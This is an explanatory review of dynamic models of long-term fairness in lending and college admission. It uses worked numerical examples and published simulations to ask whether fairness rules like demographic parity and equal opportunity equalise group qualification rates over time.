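# Can fairness rules in lending and hiring equalise group qualifications over time? Dynamic models and their evidence

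## How decisions feed back into qualifications, and what equality means here

When banks, employers and universities select people, they affect who applies later and how well prepared those applicants are. A loan improves the borrower's credit record if it is repaid and damages that record if the borrower defaults. Workers who never see anyone from their neighbourhood get hired may not bother to train. Research on long-term fairness studies these effects for groups that start out unequal. One of its central questions is whether rules that make today's decisions fairer also make the groups' qualifications more equal over time. In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) contrast long-term fairness with static fairness, which judges decisions at a single moment and treats the population as constant.

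The models compare two groups. A group's qualification rate, q, is the share of its members who would repay the loan or do the job well. Group A starts with the higher rate, q_A, and group B with the lower, q_B.

### One round of lending

Take a lender with 1,000 applicants from each group. In A, 600 would repay, and in B, 300 would, so q_A is 60% and q_B is 30%. The lender cannot see who these people are. It sees only a score in one of three bands. Of the people who would repay, 60% score in the top band, 30% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. Of those who would default, 10% score in the top band, 30% in the middle and 60% at the bottom. These shares are the same in both groups. A repaid loan earns the lender one unit and a default costs it one unit. (Real lenders lose much more on a default than they earn in interest, but equal stakes keep the arithmetic short, and none of these figures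 comes from a real lender.)

A lender that maximises this round's profit and ignores later rounds follows a myopic policy. It lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above the break-even point, which is the loss on a default divided by the sum of that loss and the profit on a repaid loan (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020, *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*). The break-even point here is 50%. In group A, 90% of top-band applicants and 60% of middle-band applicants would repay, so the lender accepts both bands. In group B the figures are 72% and 30%, so it accepts only the top band. In each group the lender uses a threshold policy, which accepts everyone above some cut-off. Zhang and colleagues prove that a threshold policy is the most profitable kind whenever higher scores mean better odds of repayment, and that this stays true under the common fairness rules.

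The lender accepts middle-band applicants from A and rejects those from B, even though their scores are the same. This does not happen in every model. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the score contains all the relevant information about repayment, so a myopic lender uses one cut-off for everybody.

With no fairness rule in force, the myopic policy is called unconstrained. In the example it produces selection rates (the share of each group that the lender accepts) of 70% for A and 25% for B. Two fairness rules recur throughout the literature. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan whichever group they belong to. A lender that maximises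 profit subject to each rule ends up here:

| Policy | A accepted | B accepted | Qualified A accepted | Qualified B accepted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 70% | 25% | 90% | 60% | 490 |
| Equal opportunity | 40% | 25% | 60% | 60% | 430 |
| Demographic parity | 40% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 370 |

Under equal opportunity, the lender's cheapest way to comply is to stop lending to A's middle band, so A loses 300 loans and B gains none. Under demographic parity, the lender also drops A's middle band, but lends to a random half of B's. This equalises selection rates partly through under-acceptance, which means rejecting qualified people from A, and partly through over-acceptance, which means accepting unqualified people from B. Of the people rejected from A, 180 would have repaid, and 105 of the 150 extra borrowers from B default.

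Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because a lender can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still comply, as long as the acceptance rates match. They also point out that a lender with perfect foresight would violate demographic parity. If 60% of A and 30% of B would repay, the lender would accept exactly those people, and that policy satisfies equal opportunity.

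The lender's records give a poor picture of this. Under the unconstrained policy, it sees 540 repayments out of 700 loans in A and 180 out of 250 in B, or 77% against 72%. This recorded gap of five points is much smaller than the thirty-point gap between the groups as a whole. Researchers call such data selectively labelled because outcomes are known only for the people who got loans.

### The response, and the next round

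What happens next depends on four numbers, the transition rates. Each gives the chance that a person is qualified next round, given whether they are qualified now and whether the lender accepted them. Suppose that 90% of qualified people who get the loan remain qualified, against 70% of those the lender turns away. Suppose also that 30% of unqualified people who get the loan become qualified, against 10% of those who do not. Then, following Zhang and colleagues, the new rate is

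next q = q × (share of the qualified who stay qualified) + (1 − q) × (share of the unqualified who become qualified).

Under the unconstrained policy, group A's 600 qualified people account for 528 of the next round's qualified people, and its 400 unqualified people account for another 72, so the total stays at 600. In group B, qualified people account for 246 and unqualified people for 84. The total is 330, so q_B rises from 30% to 33%.

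Group A is at an equilibrium, so its rate stays the same from one round to the next. Group B's rate is still changing, and plotting next round's rate against this round's shows where it is heading. The group improves where this curve lies above the diagonal, on which the two rates are equal, and declines where the curve lies below it. Points where the curve meets the diagonal are equilibria. While the lender accepts only the top band, the curve is the straight line 0.12 + 0.7q, where q is this round's rate, and it meets the diagonal at 40%. Once the lender also accepts the middle band, the line becomes 0.18 + 0.7q and meets the diagonal at 60%. The lender switches when q reaches 50%, because in this example a middle-band applicant's chance of repaying equals the group's overall rate. At that point the curve jumps from 47% to 53%.

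So group B climbs to 40% and stops there, although its members respond to loans exactly as A's do. Both equilibria are stable, meaning that small disturbances die out. If a good year lifts B from 40% to 45%, the rate falls to 43.5%, then 42.5%, and continues back towards 40%. If something lifts it to 52%, the lender relaxes its cut-off and B rises to 60%. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here, rates below 50% lead to the lower equilibrium and all others lead to the higher one. With a finely graded score, the jump would become a steep stretch of curve crossing the diagonal near 50%. That crossing would be an unstable equilibrium, meaning that the slightest push would send a group away from it.

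Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists whenever cut-offs vary continuously with the qualification rates. Whether there is only one depends on the transition rates and the scores, and this affects much of the later argument.

### What counts as equality

*From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) models how an institution's selections change each group's qualifications from round to round, and its definition of equality fits the question best. A policy achieves social equality if the gap between the groups' qualification rates, q_A and q_B, tends to zero over time for every pair of starting rates.

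A policy passes this test only if it equalises the groups' qualifications from every starting point, and the unconstrained policy in the example does not. Groups that start at 45% and 30% both end at 40%, because both start in the lower basin, but groups that start at 60% and 30% end at 60% and 40%. In the second case the gap narrows from thirty percentage points to twenty, which a reader of the first few rounds of data could easily mistake for the beginning of convergence.

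Equal opportunity satisfies the definition of social equality. Scores are distributed the same way in both groups among qualified people, and likewise among unqualified people, so the rule amounts to one shared cut-off. Both groups then follow the same line each round, and the gap shrinks by at least 30% every time. But both end up at 40%. Group A falls from 60% to 54%, then to just under 50%, and eventually to 40%, while group B reaches the same level it would have reached with no rule. Demographic parity brings both groups to 40% a little faster. The definition doesn't set the level at which groups become equal, so a policy can satisfy it by making one group worse off and the other no better.

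Equality at 60% was also possible. If the lender had accepted the middle band in both groups from the start, q_B would have passed 50% after four rounds, and from then on profit alone would have kept the lender at the lenient cut-off. These results depend on the four transition rates, which generously assume that even people who default gain, on average, from having had the loan.

Groups can receive equal decisions without being equally qualified. Demographic parity equalises selection rates in the first round, while the qualification rates are still 60% and 30%. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference between equal decisions and equal outcomes with a lending simulation in *Simulating Eutopia*. They trained one automated lender to equalise approval rates among creditworthy applicants and another to equalise the average wealth of men and women. The first met its target early,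 after which the constraint no longer affected its choices and it behaved like a plain profit-maximiser. The second closed the wealth gap and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. However, wealth is not a qualification rate, and the simulation favours generous lending by design because borrowers who default lose no wealth. Its population comes from a dataset released in 1996.

Mouzannar and colleagues give college degrees in the United States as an example, which gives a sense of the time involved. In 1967, 13% of men aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree, compared with 8% of women. By 2015, nearly half a century later, the figures had risen to 32% and 33%. Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, is one reported cause.

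### People who change, and pools that change

A lender that measures q_B among its applicants can see it rise without anyone in group B becoming more creditworthy. In the first round, the unconstrained lender turned away 750 people from B, of whom 120 would have repaid and 630 would not. If nobody's finances change but half of the rejected stop applying, the remaining pool has 240 people who would repay and 385 who would not, which raises the repayment rate from 30% to 38%. This apparent improvement is larger than the real one of three points in the worked example, and it comes entirely from people leaving the pool.

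Mouzannar and colleagues acknowledge that their equations could describe a policy that changes people or one that only filters them over time while society stays the same. When they speak of social equality, they assume that people actually change, and the term would mean little otherwise.

Some models let people leave the applicant pool. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models users who stay with a system or quit according to how well it serves them. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) adds fairness rules to such a model. The number of applicants from a group next round equals the current number times a retention rate, plus a steady flow of newcomers. A decision-maker that minimises its total error gives more weight to the larger group. Its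 decisions then suit the smaller group less well, so more of that group's members leave and the larger group gains still more weight. Under fairly mild conditions, once a group's share starts to fall it keeps falling, and the group can disappear from the pool. The usual fairness rules prevent this only if they equalise whatever makes people stay.

Both processes can run at once, as in the simulation by Palit and colleagues, where repaid loans change wealth and past approvals separately affect each person's chance of applying. Under the equal-opportunity lenders, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Comparing approval rates among the remaining applicants would have left out the people who had stopped applying.

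### Where the question came from

Economists first raised this feedback loop in work on statistical discrimination, where an employer with no prejudice uses group membership to estimate something it cannot observe. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the subject to two papers that explain inequality differently. Edmund Phelps, in 1972, took some difference between the groups as given. An employer who sees a noisy test result estimates a worker's skill as a weighted average of the result and the group's mean, and the noisier the test, the more the mean counts. The middle-band applicant from B is treated the same way. Kenneth Arrow's 1973 paper grew out of a 1971 Princeton conference whose papers Ashenfelter and Rees collected in *Discrimination in labor markets*. Arrow started from identical groups and let employers' beliefs about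 them become self-confirming, which made the group averages a result of the model and gave the feedback loop its first form. Fang and Moro add that most such models explain why inequality persists but not which group ends up behind. They found only a small literature that followed groups through time.

By 2016, computer scientists had precise fairness rules for single decisions but little account of their consequences. In 2018, Liu and colleagues asked how one round of lending under those rules changes the average credit score of the disadvantaged group, and found that it can rise, stagnate or fall. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) still treats their paper as the seminal one. Liu and colleagues deliberately modelled only one round, arguing that other economic forces may outweigh the effect of selection over longer periods. Also in 2018, Mouzannar and colleagues modelled repeated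 rounds, which let them study where the groups end up.

### The responses that models assume

The models differ most in how they assume people react to a decision, and researchers have not agreed on which assumption is right. In Liu and colleagues' model, repayment raises a borrower's credit score, default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. A loan that ends in default therefore harms the borrower, whereas in the worked example above it helped.

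Mouzannar and colleagues have people react to selection rates, so the reaction of a member of group B depends on how many of B's qualified and unqualified members the institution accepted last time. Zhang and colleagues represent all reactions through the four transition rates and describe two opposing effects. Acceptance can help people through money, training or encouragement, but it can also reduce the motivation of those who no longer need to try.

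In economic models that build on Arrow's work, workers decide whether to acquire a skill by comparing its cost with the better job it is likely to bring. A standard that is almost impossible to meet therefore discourages training about as much as one that everybody passes. In other models, people instead imitate those around them who seem to be doing well, so it matters a good deal whether the two groups mix. Over a long enough period, the applicants are a new generation whose starting point depends on what their parents earned, owned or learned.

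## Credit scores that rise with repayment and fall with default

In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score and a default takes away 150. If p is an applicant's chance of repaying, a loan changes that applicant's score on average by

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150 points.

The applicant's score rises on average only if p, the chance of repayment, is above two-thirds. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when p is above four-fifths. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would gain about 19 points on average from a loan, but a lender that cares only about profit would refuse it. An applicant with a 60% chance would lose 15 points on average, so refusal protects the applicant as well as the lender.

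Most of the paper's results assume that a lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than a borrower needs for a loan to raise their expected score, because a lender can lose the whole loan but gain only the interest. Under this assumption, a lender with no fairness rule never lowers a group's average score, since every loan it makes raises the borrower's expected score. A fairness rule can lead the lender to approve applicants with lower scores, and the effect on group B depends on how much lower those scores are.

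### The outcome curve

The table shows a hypothetical group B, ranked by credit score and divided into fifths. The lender earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default. The last column gives the change in B's average score if the lender approves everyone in that fifth and all higher-scoring fifths, assuming that people who get no loan keep the same score.

| Fifth of B, best scores first | Chance of repaying | Lender's profit per loan | Score change per loan | Change in B's average |
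|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | +0.50 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| Second | 75% | −0.25 | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| Third | 60% | −1.00 | −15 | +11.25 |
| Fourth | 45% | −1.75 | −48.75 | +1.5 |
| Fifth | 30% | −2.50 | −82.5 | −15 |

Liu and colleagues plot the last column against the selection rate and call this the outcome curve. It rises to a peak and then falls, because a threshold lender starts with its best applicants and each further loan does less good than the one before. The unconstrained lender stops at 20%, while B gains most at 40%. Beyond about 62%, B gains less than it would with no fairness rule, and they call this relative harm. At about 82%, B's average stagnates, and beyond that it falls, which is active harm.

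A fairness rule's position on this curve depends heavily on the size of group B. Suppose the fifths of group A have repayment chances of 98%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 60%, so that an unconstrained lender accepts 80% of A. Under demographic parity, the lender keeps raising the shared selection rate as long as the next fifth of A and the next fifth of B are profitable together. If the groups are equally large, it stops at 40%, which is also the best rate for B. If B makes up 18% of the population, the lender goes on to 60%. If B makes up 10%, it goes to 80%, and B's average rises by only 1.5 points. When B is small, the lender's losses on B's borrowers are small compared with the profit it would lose by rejecting good applicants from A.

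Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If lending to B at A's usual rate would lower B's average score, demographic parity lowers it whenever B is a small enough share of the population.

Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way, though by less in this example. When B is 10% of the population, the lender lends to 60% of B rather than 80%. The paper proves that equal opportunity is the safer rule when B's scores have the same distribution as A's, shifted lower, and lending to everyone above B's own average would still raise B's scores. In other cases, equal opportunity can be the riskier rule.

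Equal opportunity can also lead to too little lending, with group B getting fewer loans than an unconstrained lender would give it. This can happen when scores within B are very unequal. If a few people in B have excellent scores and almost everyone else has very poor ones, the unconstrained lender may already accept a larger share of the people who would repay in B than in A. It can then comply with equal opportunity partly by refusing people from B whom it would otherwise have accepted. Demographic parity never reduces lending to B as long as the unconstrained lender accepts a smaller share of B than of A.

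These results assume that the lender reads the scores correctly. A lender that systematically underestimates B lends too little to B under every rule, which makes it more likely that a rule adding loans will help. Liu and colleagues also suggest that, instead of following a fairness rule, the lender could set B's cut-off to raise B's average score as much as possible, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table, the lender would accept the second fifth and stop there, losing a quarter of a unit of profit per extra loan. The lender would need to know fairly well how loans affect scores.

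In the example, the unconstrained lender raises A's average score by 45.6 points and B's by 10.5, so the gap between the groups grows by about 35 points. With equally large groups, demographic parity reduces that growth to about 13 points, mostly by cutting A's gain to 27, while B's rises only to 14. Under the assumed score changes, A gains more at any shared selection rate, because the people accepted from A are more likely to repay than those accepted from B. As long as A's scores are higher across the whole range, demographic parity can't narrow the gap in average scores until members of A start to reach the top of the scale.

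### The 2003 credit scores

To see which of these cases might be realistic, Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. Group A was non-Hispanic white people, who made up 82% of the simulated population, and group B was black people, who made up 18%. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of repaying at a given score separately for each group because it differed somewhat between them.

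When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered group B's average score. Equal opportunity changed it by about as much as the unconstrained policy did, and neither caused a decline. With the same people and rules, but a default costing ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered B's average. The lender then breaks even at a repayment probability of 10/11, or 91%, so it can make many more loans under a fairness rule before reaching applicants whom a loan would hurt.

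The exercise uses real scores and default rates, though they are more than twenty years old. The score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and only field evidence on how loans affect borrowers' scores could support or correct them.

The lender may also benefit from some of the extra loans. A borrower exactly at the four-fifths line brings no expected profit this round but gains 30 points on average, so may be a better customer next time. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) work out when this benefits the lender by comparing lenders that put different weights on fairness, judging each on the population that its own decisions produce. When the fairness goal only adds loans, a lender does better with some weight on fairness than with none if a marginal borrower from B costs it less in the next round after a loan than after a refusal.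 If the goal also reduces lending to A, the lender's gain on B has to outweigh its loss on A.

On FICO data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that lenders with a small weight on fairness could have improved profit, fairness or both, without worsening either, by choosing a larger weight. That result holds for a lender that counts only the loans it makes. If a lender also counts each wrongly refused applicant as an error, its figures can improve as applicants become less creditworthy, because it has fewer good applicants to refuse by mistake. An improvement for the lender is therefore weak evidence that q_B has risen.

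### From one round to a hundred

Srinivasan, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated Liu and colleagues' lending problem over 100 steps (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). At each step, the bank sees applicants' scores and groups and decides whom to accept. Repayments and defaults then change the population's scores before the next step. The simulation measures a group's credit by its average chance of repaying, which is its qualification rate.

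The final gap between q_A and q_B was wider under equal opportunity than under the unconstrained policy. The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for group B, and the extra defaults pulled B's scores down. In Liu and colleagues' FICO run, the two policies had looked much alike after one round. Group B did receive considerably more loans under equal opportunity, and Srinivasan points out that judging the policies by loans could lead to the opposite verdict from judging them by credit scores. The wider gap depends on the model's settings, however. *FairSense* (2025) reports that long-term fairness in lending depends on the bank's stakes as well as on its lending rule, which is much what the one-round results suggest.

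The simulations also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and still violate it over the whole period. Suppose the bank accepts half of the creditworthy applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. If A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while B has 100 and then 50, the bank accepts 80% of A's creditworthy applicants over the two years but only 63% of B's. The gap arises because a larger share of A's creditworthy applicants applied in the second year, when the acceptance rate was higher.

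### When refusal also does damage

Liu and colleagues treat refusal as harmless, and much of the danger of overlending follows from that. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, assume instead that refusal drags people down. Each group's chances of repaying follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and the mean of that distribution is the group's qualification rate. With the values in their main example,

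next q = 0.99 × (share accepted) × (their average chance of repaying) + 0.2 × (share refused).

A person with chance p of repaying adds 0.99p to next round's rate if accepted and 0.2 if refused. Lending therefore helps the group whenever p is above roughly 20%, compared with Liu and colleagues' figure of 67%. The lender in the example charges 25% interest and loses the whole loan on a default, so it still breaks even at p = 80%. Nearly every loan that a fairness rule might add now helps the group.

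For any fixed cut-off, the formula also takes both groups to the same equilibrium, wherever they started. (Williams and Kolter proved that an equilibrium exists, and checked numerically that there is only one.) A myopic lender uses one fixed cut-off for everybody, so the groups converge without a fairness rule, and the policy achieves social equality. But solving the equation with the example's values gives a low level for both groups, about 23%, because a lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment refuses most people in a weak group, and each refusal weakens the group further.

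The groups split permanently when the lender looks ahead and treats them separately. In the example, the lender values a profit at 60% of the same profit one round earlier. It will then lend at a loss for a while to build up a group of good customers, but only if the group can improve soon enough to repay the investment. A group that starts with a qualification rate of 76% or more rises to 97.6%, while a group that starts lower ends at 61.7%. The lender requires a much better chance of repayment from members of the weaker group. Even so, that group, B, ends up far better qualified than under the myopic lender, which leaves both groups at 23%.

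Fairness rules close the split in this model. Williams and Kolter consider rules under which the group with the lower qualification rate never faces the higher cut-off. These include demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single cut-off for everyone. A lower cut-off leads to a higher equilibrium as long as it stays above the 20% line, and in the example the lender would have to charge almost 400% interest before it wanted to go below that. So B, whose cut-off is no higher than A's, moves towards an equilibrium at least as high as A's. Since B starts below A, the two rates must meet, and from then on the groups face the same cut-off. The proof treats the rates as moving smoothly, although the model moves in discrete rounds and one group could jump past the other. It also requires both groups to respond to loans and refusals in the same way.

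Williams and Kolter then ran the model on the same 2003 credit data with an interest rate of 21%. Without a fairness rule, group A became much better off and group B stagnated. Equal opportunity improved both groups. A single cut-off brought the groups together but left both worse off than any other policy. Demographic parity hurt group A for a time, then raised both groups above A's starting level. Liu and colleagues had used these data to show that demographic parity harmed group B. The two results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about people who don't get loans.

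The two groups generally do not converge if the lender sorts one less accurately than the other. Suppose a lender accepts half of a group whose average chance of repaying is 50%. If the lender sorts well and the accepted half averages 80%, the formula gives a rate of about 50% in the next round. If the lender has poorer information and the accepted half averages 65%, the rate falls to 42%. Williams and Kolter prove that fairness rules still equalise the groups when these errors are equal in both, but at a lower repayment rate. When the errors are larger in one group, the two never converge except in a few contrived cases. This is probably their most important result in practice, because automated systems often predict less accurately for minorities. However, groups can still converge under some kinds of misjudgement in Mouzannar and colleagues' model, and Williams and Kolter conclude that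 the effect of stereotypes varies from model to model.

### Applicants who stop applying

In the models described so far, everyone keeps applying, but two simulations from 2026 let people drop out. The simulation by Palit and colleagues contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women. A group applies more often as its wealth grows and as it receives approvals. The lenders learned by trial and error over 1,000 episodes of 200 decision rounds each, then operated for 3,000 more episodes. The table shows averages over ten runs for lenders that had learned to anticipate how applicants would respond.

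| What the lender pursues besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Equal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Equal average wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |

Equal approval rates did very little to narrow the wealth gap because the men started out wealthier and so applied more. The lender followed the rule for everyone who applied, but men filed four times as many applications as women and so received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked early at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the men's share rose to 9–12%.

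Most lenders that had learned without taking applicants' responses into account ended up approving nearly everybody, which removes any unfairness from the decisions. But they also produced the largest wealth gaps, above 3,000, with men gaining about ten times as much as women.

Pursuing equal wealth worked far better because the men's greater tendency to apply kept pushing the gap open, so the constraint stayed in force. But each person's chance of defaulting stays fixed throughout the experiments, so q_A and q_B cannot change, and the simulation can't show whether any of these lenders would equalise them.

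In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues model the decision to leave more explicitly. Their lending scenario runs for five rounds on synthetic data, with 4,000 applicants to train the lender's model and 1,000 to test it. Each applicant knows ten others, eight of them from the same group. Refused applicants withdraw if they would have repaid and the lender has turned them down twice in a row. They also withdraw if, among the people they know, the lender is refusing their own group more often than the other. Applicants whom the lender correctly refuses as likely defaulters leave as well, which is one reason so few remain at the end.

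Besides the two familiar rules, Dankloff and colleagues tested a counterfactual rule, which requires that an applicant's chance of approval at a chosen future round would be the same if they belonged to the other group. The unfairness score in the table measures how far earlier decisions have, cumulatively, made the groups' outcomes diverge. A score of zero is perfectly fair.

| Rule | Still applying in round 5 | Gap between groups in round 2 (points) | Gap in round 5 (points) | Unfairness in round 5 | Accuracy in round 5 |
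|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 26.6 | 14.0 | 0.244 | 73.4% |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 9.4 | 2.8 | 0.610 | 68.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.329 | 69.0% |
| Counterfactual | 24.2% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.053 | 68.3% |

The two gap columns compare the shares of each group that still apply. With no rule, group B left much faster than A, and the lender's unfairness score was lower than when the authors kept everyone in the pool. The score no longer counted some of the people the lender had treated worst. Demographic parity and equal opportunity kept more people applying and narrowed the gap in withdrawals, although demographic parity overcorrected and drove group A out faster. Both rules scored worse on long-term unfairness than no rule.

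The counterfactual rule looks best on almost everything except accuracy, but it was trained towards a goal close to the unfairness score. Both the rule and the score come from the same earlier work on long-term fairness. The simulation also raises each feature that feeds into creditworthiness by 1.0 per round for members of A and by 0.2 for members of B, whatever the lender decides. The groups would drift apart even if the lender refused everybody, so part of the unfairness in the table probably comes from this built-in difference, not the lending.

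## Qualifications that respond to a group's selection rate

In the lending models, a person's prospects change because that person received a loan or a refusal. Mouzannar and colleagues instead let people react to how an institution treats their group as a whole. Their running example is college admission, where next year's applicants are different people from this year's. A teenager who sees many older neighbours go to college may study harder, or may decide that there is no need to. The next qualification rate has the same form as in the first worked example:

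next q = q × f1 + (1 − q) × f0,

where f1 is the share of qualified people who stay qualified and f0 is the share of unqualified people who become qualified. Here, however, f1 and f0 are not fixed. Each can be any smooth function of two numbers: qualified people whom the institution selects, as a share of the group, and unqualified people whom it selects, also as a share of the group. If 30% of group B is qualified and a college admits all of those people and nobody else, the two numbers are 30% and 0%. Because f1 and f0 can take almost any shape, the theorems cover encouragement, complacency and much else. For the same reason, they leave open which response is real.

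The model also assumes that the institution can see exactly who is qualified and that both groups respond in the same way to the same selection rates. Zhang and colleagues do not always make the second assumption. People in the model pay attention only to selections from their own group, so one group can affect the other only through the institution's policy. Mouzannar and colleagues defend this last simplification by arguing that influence across groups is probably weaker than influence within them.

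With no fairness rule, the institution accepts exactly the qualified people, like the lender with perfect foresight, so each group's selection rate equals its qualification rate. This already satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity, the only fairness rule the paper studies.

### Two ways to equalise selection rates

Suppose again that q_A is 60% and q_B is 30%. With no rule, the selection rates are also 60% and 30%. The institution can comply with demographic parity by rejecting half of A's qualified people, which lowers A's rate to 30% (under-acceptance), or by accepting 43% of B's unqualified people, which raises B's rate to 60% (over-acceptance). It could also choose a common rate between 30% and 60%, but Mouzannar and colleagues prove that an institution maximising this round's profit has no reason to.

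Suppose the institution earns 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 3 on each unqualified person. Between 30% and 60%, each one-point increase in the shared selection rate adds 1% of A, all of them qualified, and 1% of B, all of them unqualified. The gain is proportional to A's share of the population and the loss to three times B's share, so every increase in this range is profitable if A makes up more than 75% of the population. The institution then raises the rate to 60% and over-accepts. If A makes up less than 75%, it stops at 30% and under-accepts.

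The size of the gap does not affect this choice. Two colleges with the same stakes and equally qualified applicants could respond to the same law in opposite ways if B made up 20% of applicants at one and 30% at the other. In the credit-score model, too, the lender approved applicants further down B's ranking when group B was small. The lender in the first worked example used a little of both responses because it could not tell who would repay.

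### When the groups would converge anyway

Mouzannar and colleagues start with the case in which the groups become equal without a fairness rule, which they treat as a kind of natural equality. Both groups follow the same curve, so they end at the same rate from every pair of starting points only if every starting point leads to a single equilibrium. For their proofs, they assume slightly more, that any gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. They also assume that change is gradual, which ensures that A never falls behind B.

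Under-acceptance preserves natural equality. The institution treats B exactly as it would with no rule, and it now selects the same share of A as of B, all of them qualified. Both groups therefore have the same f1 and f0, and

next gap = gap × (f1 − f0).

Since f1 and f0 lie between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks unless everybody keeps their present status or everybody reverses it, and natural equality rules out both extremes. The groups end up where they would have without the rule. Meanwhile, the institution turns away qualified people from A, so it never earns more than it would have otherwise.

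Over-acceptance is riskier. Group A's qualifications change as they would with no rule, but the institution selects a mixture of qualified and unqualified people from B. This mixture never occurs under the unconstrained policy, so we cannot infer from natural equality how B's members will respond to it. Mouzannar and colleagues state that over-acceptance can prevent the groups from becoming equally qualified, but give no example.

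It is easy to invent one. Suppose that everybody has a 60% chance of being qualified next round, provided that the institution accepts no unqualified people from their group. Accepting such people discourages the others, and the chance becomes 60% × (1 − u)³, where u is the share of the group consisting of unqualified people who got in. With no rule, both groups reach 60% after one round and stay there. Under over-acceptance, u is 30% in group B at the start, so q_B falls from 30% to about 21%. The institution must then accept even more unqualified people from B to match A's selection rate, which lowers q_B further. Group B ends at about 6% while A remains at 60%. (Economic models of workers who invest in skills give a more careful account of why lower standards might discourage effort.)

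When over-acceptance preserves equality, it can make the institution better off. Without the rule, the institution loses 1 for every qualified person B is missing, relative to a round in which B has caught up with A. With over-acceptance, it loses another 3 for the unqualified person it accepts instead, or 4 in total. The institution therefore gains from the rule only if the gaps, added up over all rounds, come to less than a quarter of what they would have been without it.

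If a gap of 30 points shrinks by 10% a round without the rule, the gaps over all rounds add up to 300. Over-acceptance has to bring this total below 75, so it must shrink the gap by more than 40% a round. The paper's general result is similar, in that over-acceptance raises long-run profit if equality would come slowly without the rule and comes sufficiently faster with it.

An institution loses less by selecting extra people if it can see who is nearly qualified. Like the lenders studied by Valdrighi and colleagues, it can start with people close to the break-even point, on whom it loses almost nothing this round. In Mouzannar and colleagues' model, nobody is nearly qualified, so the institution loses the full 3 on every extra person from B. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) also finds a large difference between short-run and long-run losses, under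 a fairness rule that limits the gap between the groups' average scores. In a single round, the rule can cause an arbitrarily large loss even when the groups start out very similar. Over the long run, simple policies that put improving people's scores first guarantee a small loss.

### When the groups can settle at different levels

Mouzannar and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that a profit-maximising institution will not equalise the groups by itself. They model this by allowing several stable equilibria, each with its own basin of attraction. With three stable equilibria, two groups can end up in nine combinations of equilibria. They also assume a status quo bias, meaning people qualified now are at least as likely to be qualified in the next round as people who are not.

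Under-acceptance still equalises the groups, for the same reason as before, although the proof leaves out the case in which B starts exactly on the boundary between two basins. But B follows the path it would have followed with no rule, and A's qualifications fall to B's level. If the groups started in different basins, A ends up less qualified than it would have been with no rule, and B gains nothing. The institution also earns less in the long run.

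With over-acceptance, group A follows its usual path, so if the groups converge, they converge at A's equilibrium. In that case, group B is at least as well qualified as it would have been without the rule, and the institution earns at least as much in the long run. But the groups may not converge. The paper gives only one general condition under which they do, and it requires people to respond so weakly to selection rates that the groups would converge without any rule.

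An invented example shows how much depends on the response. Let s be a group's selection rate, and suppose that everybody in the group, qualified or not, has the same chance of being qualified next round:

next q = 3s² − 2s³.

This curve lies below the diagonal when s is under 50% and above it when s is over 50%. With no fairness rule, s equals q, so q falls to zero in a group that starts below 50% and rises to 100% in a group that starts above 50%. In the last row of the table, s instead counts only the qualified people whom the institution selects.

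| Policy | q_A after one round | q_B after one round | q_A eventually | q_B eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 65% | 22% | 100% | 0% |
| Under-acceptance | 22% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-acceptance | 65% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Over-acceptance, with only qualified selections counting | 65% | 22% | 100% | 0% |

When all selections count, demographic parity equalises the groups' qualifications after one round because it gives the groups the same selection rate, s. Their qualifications then rise or fall together, depending on which form of the rule the institution chooses. The institution bases that choice only on group sizes and what it stands to gain or lose in that round.

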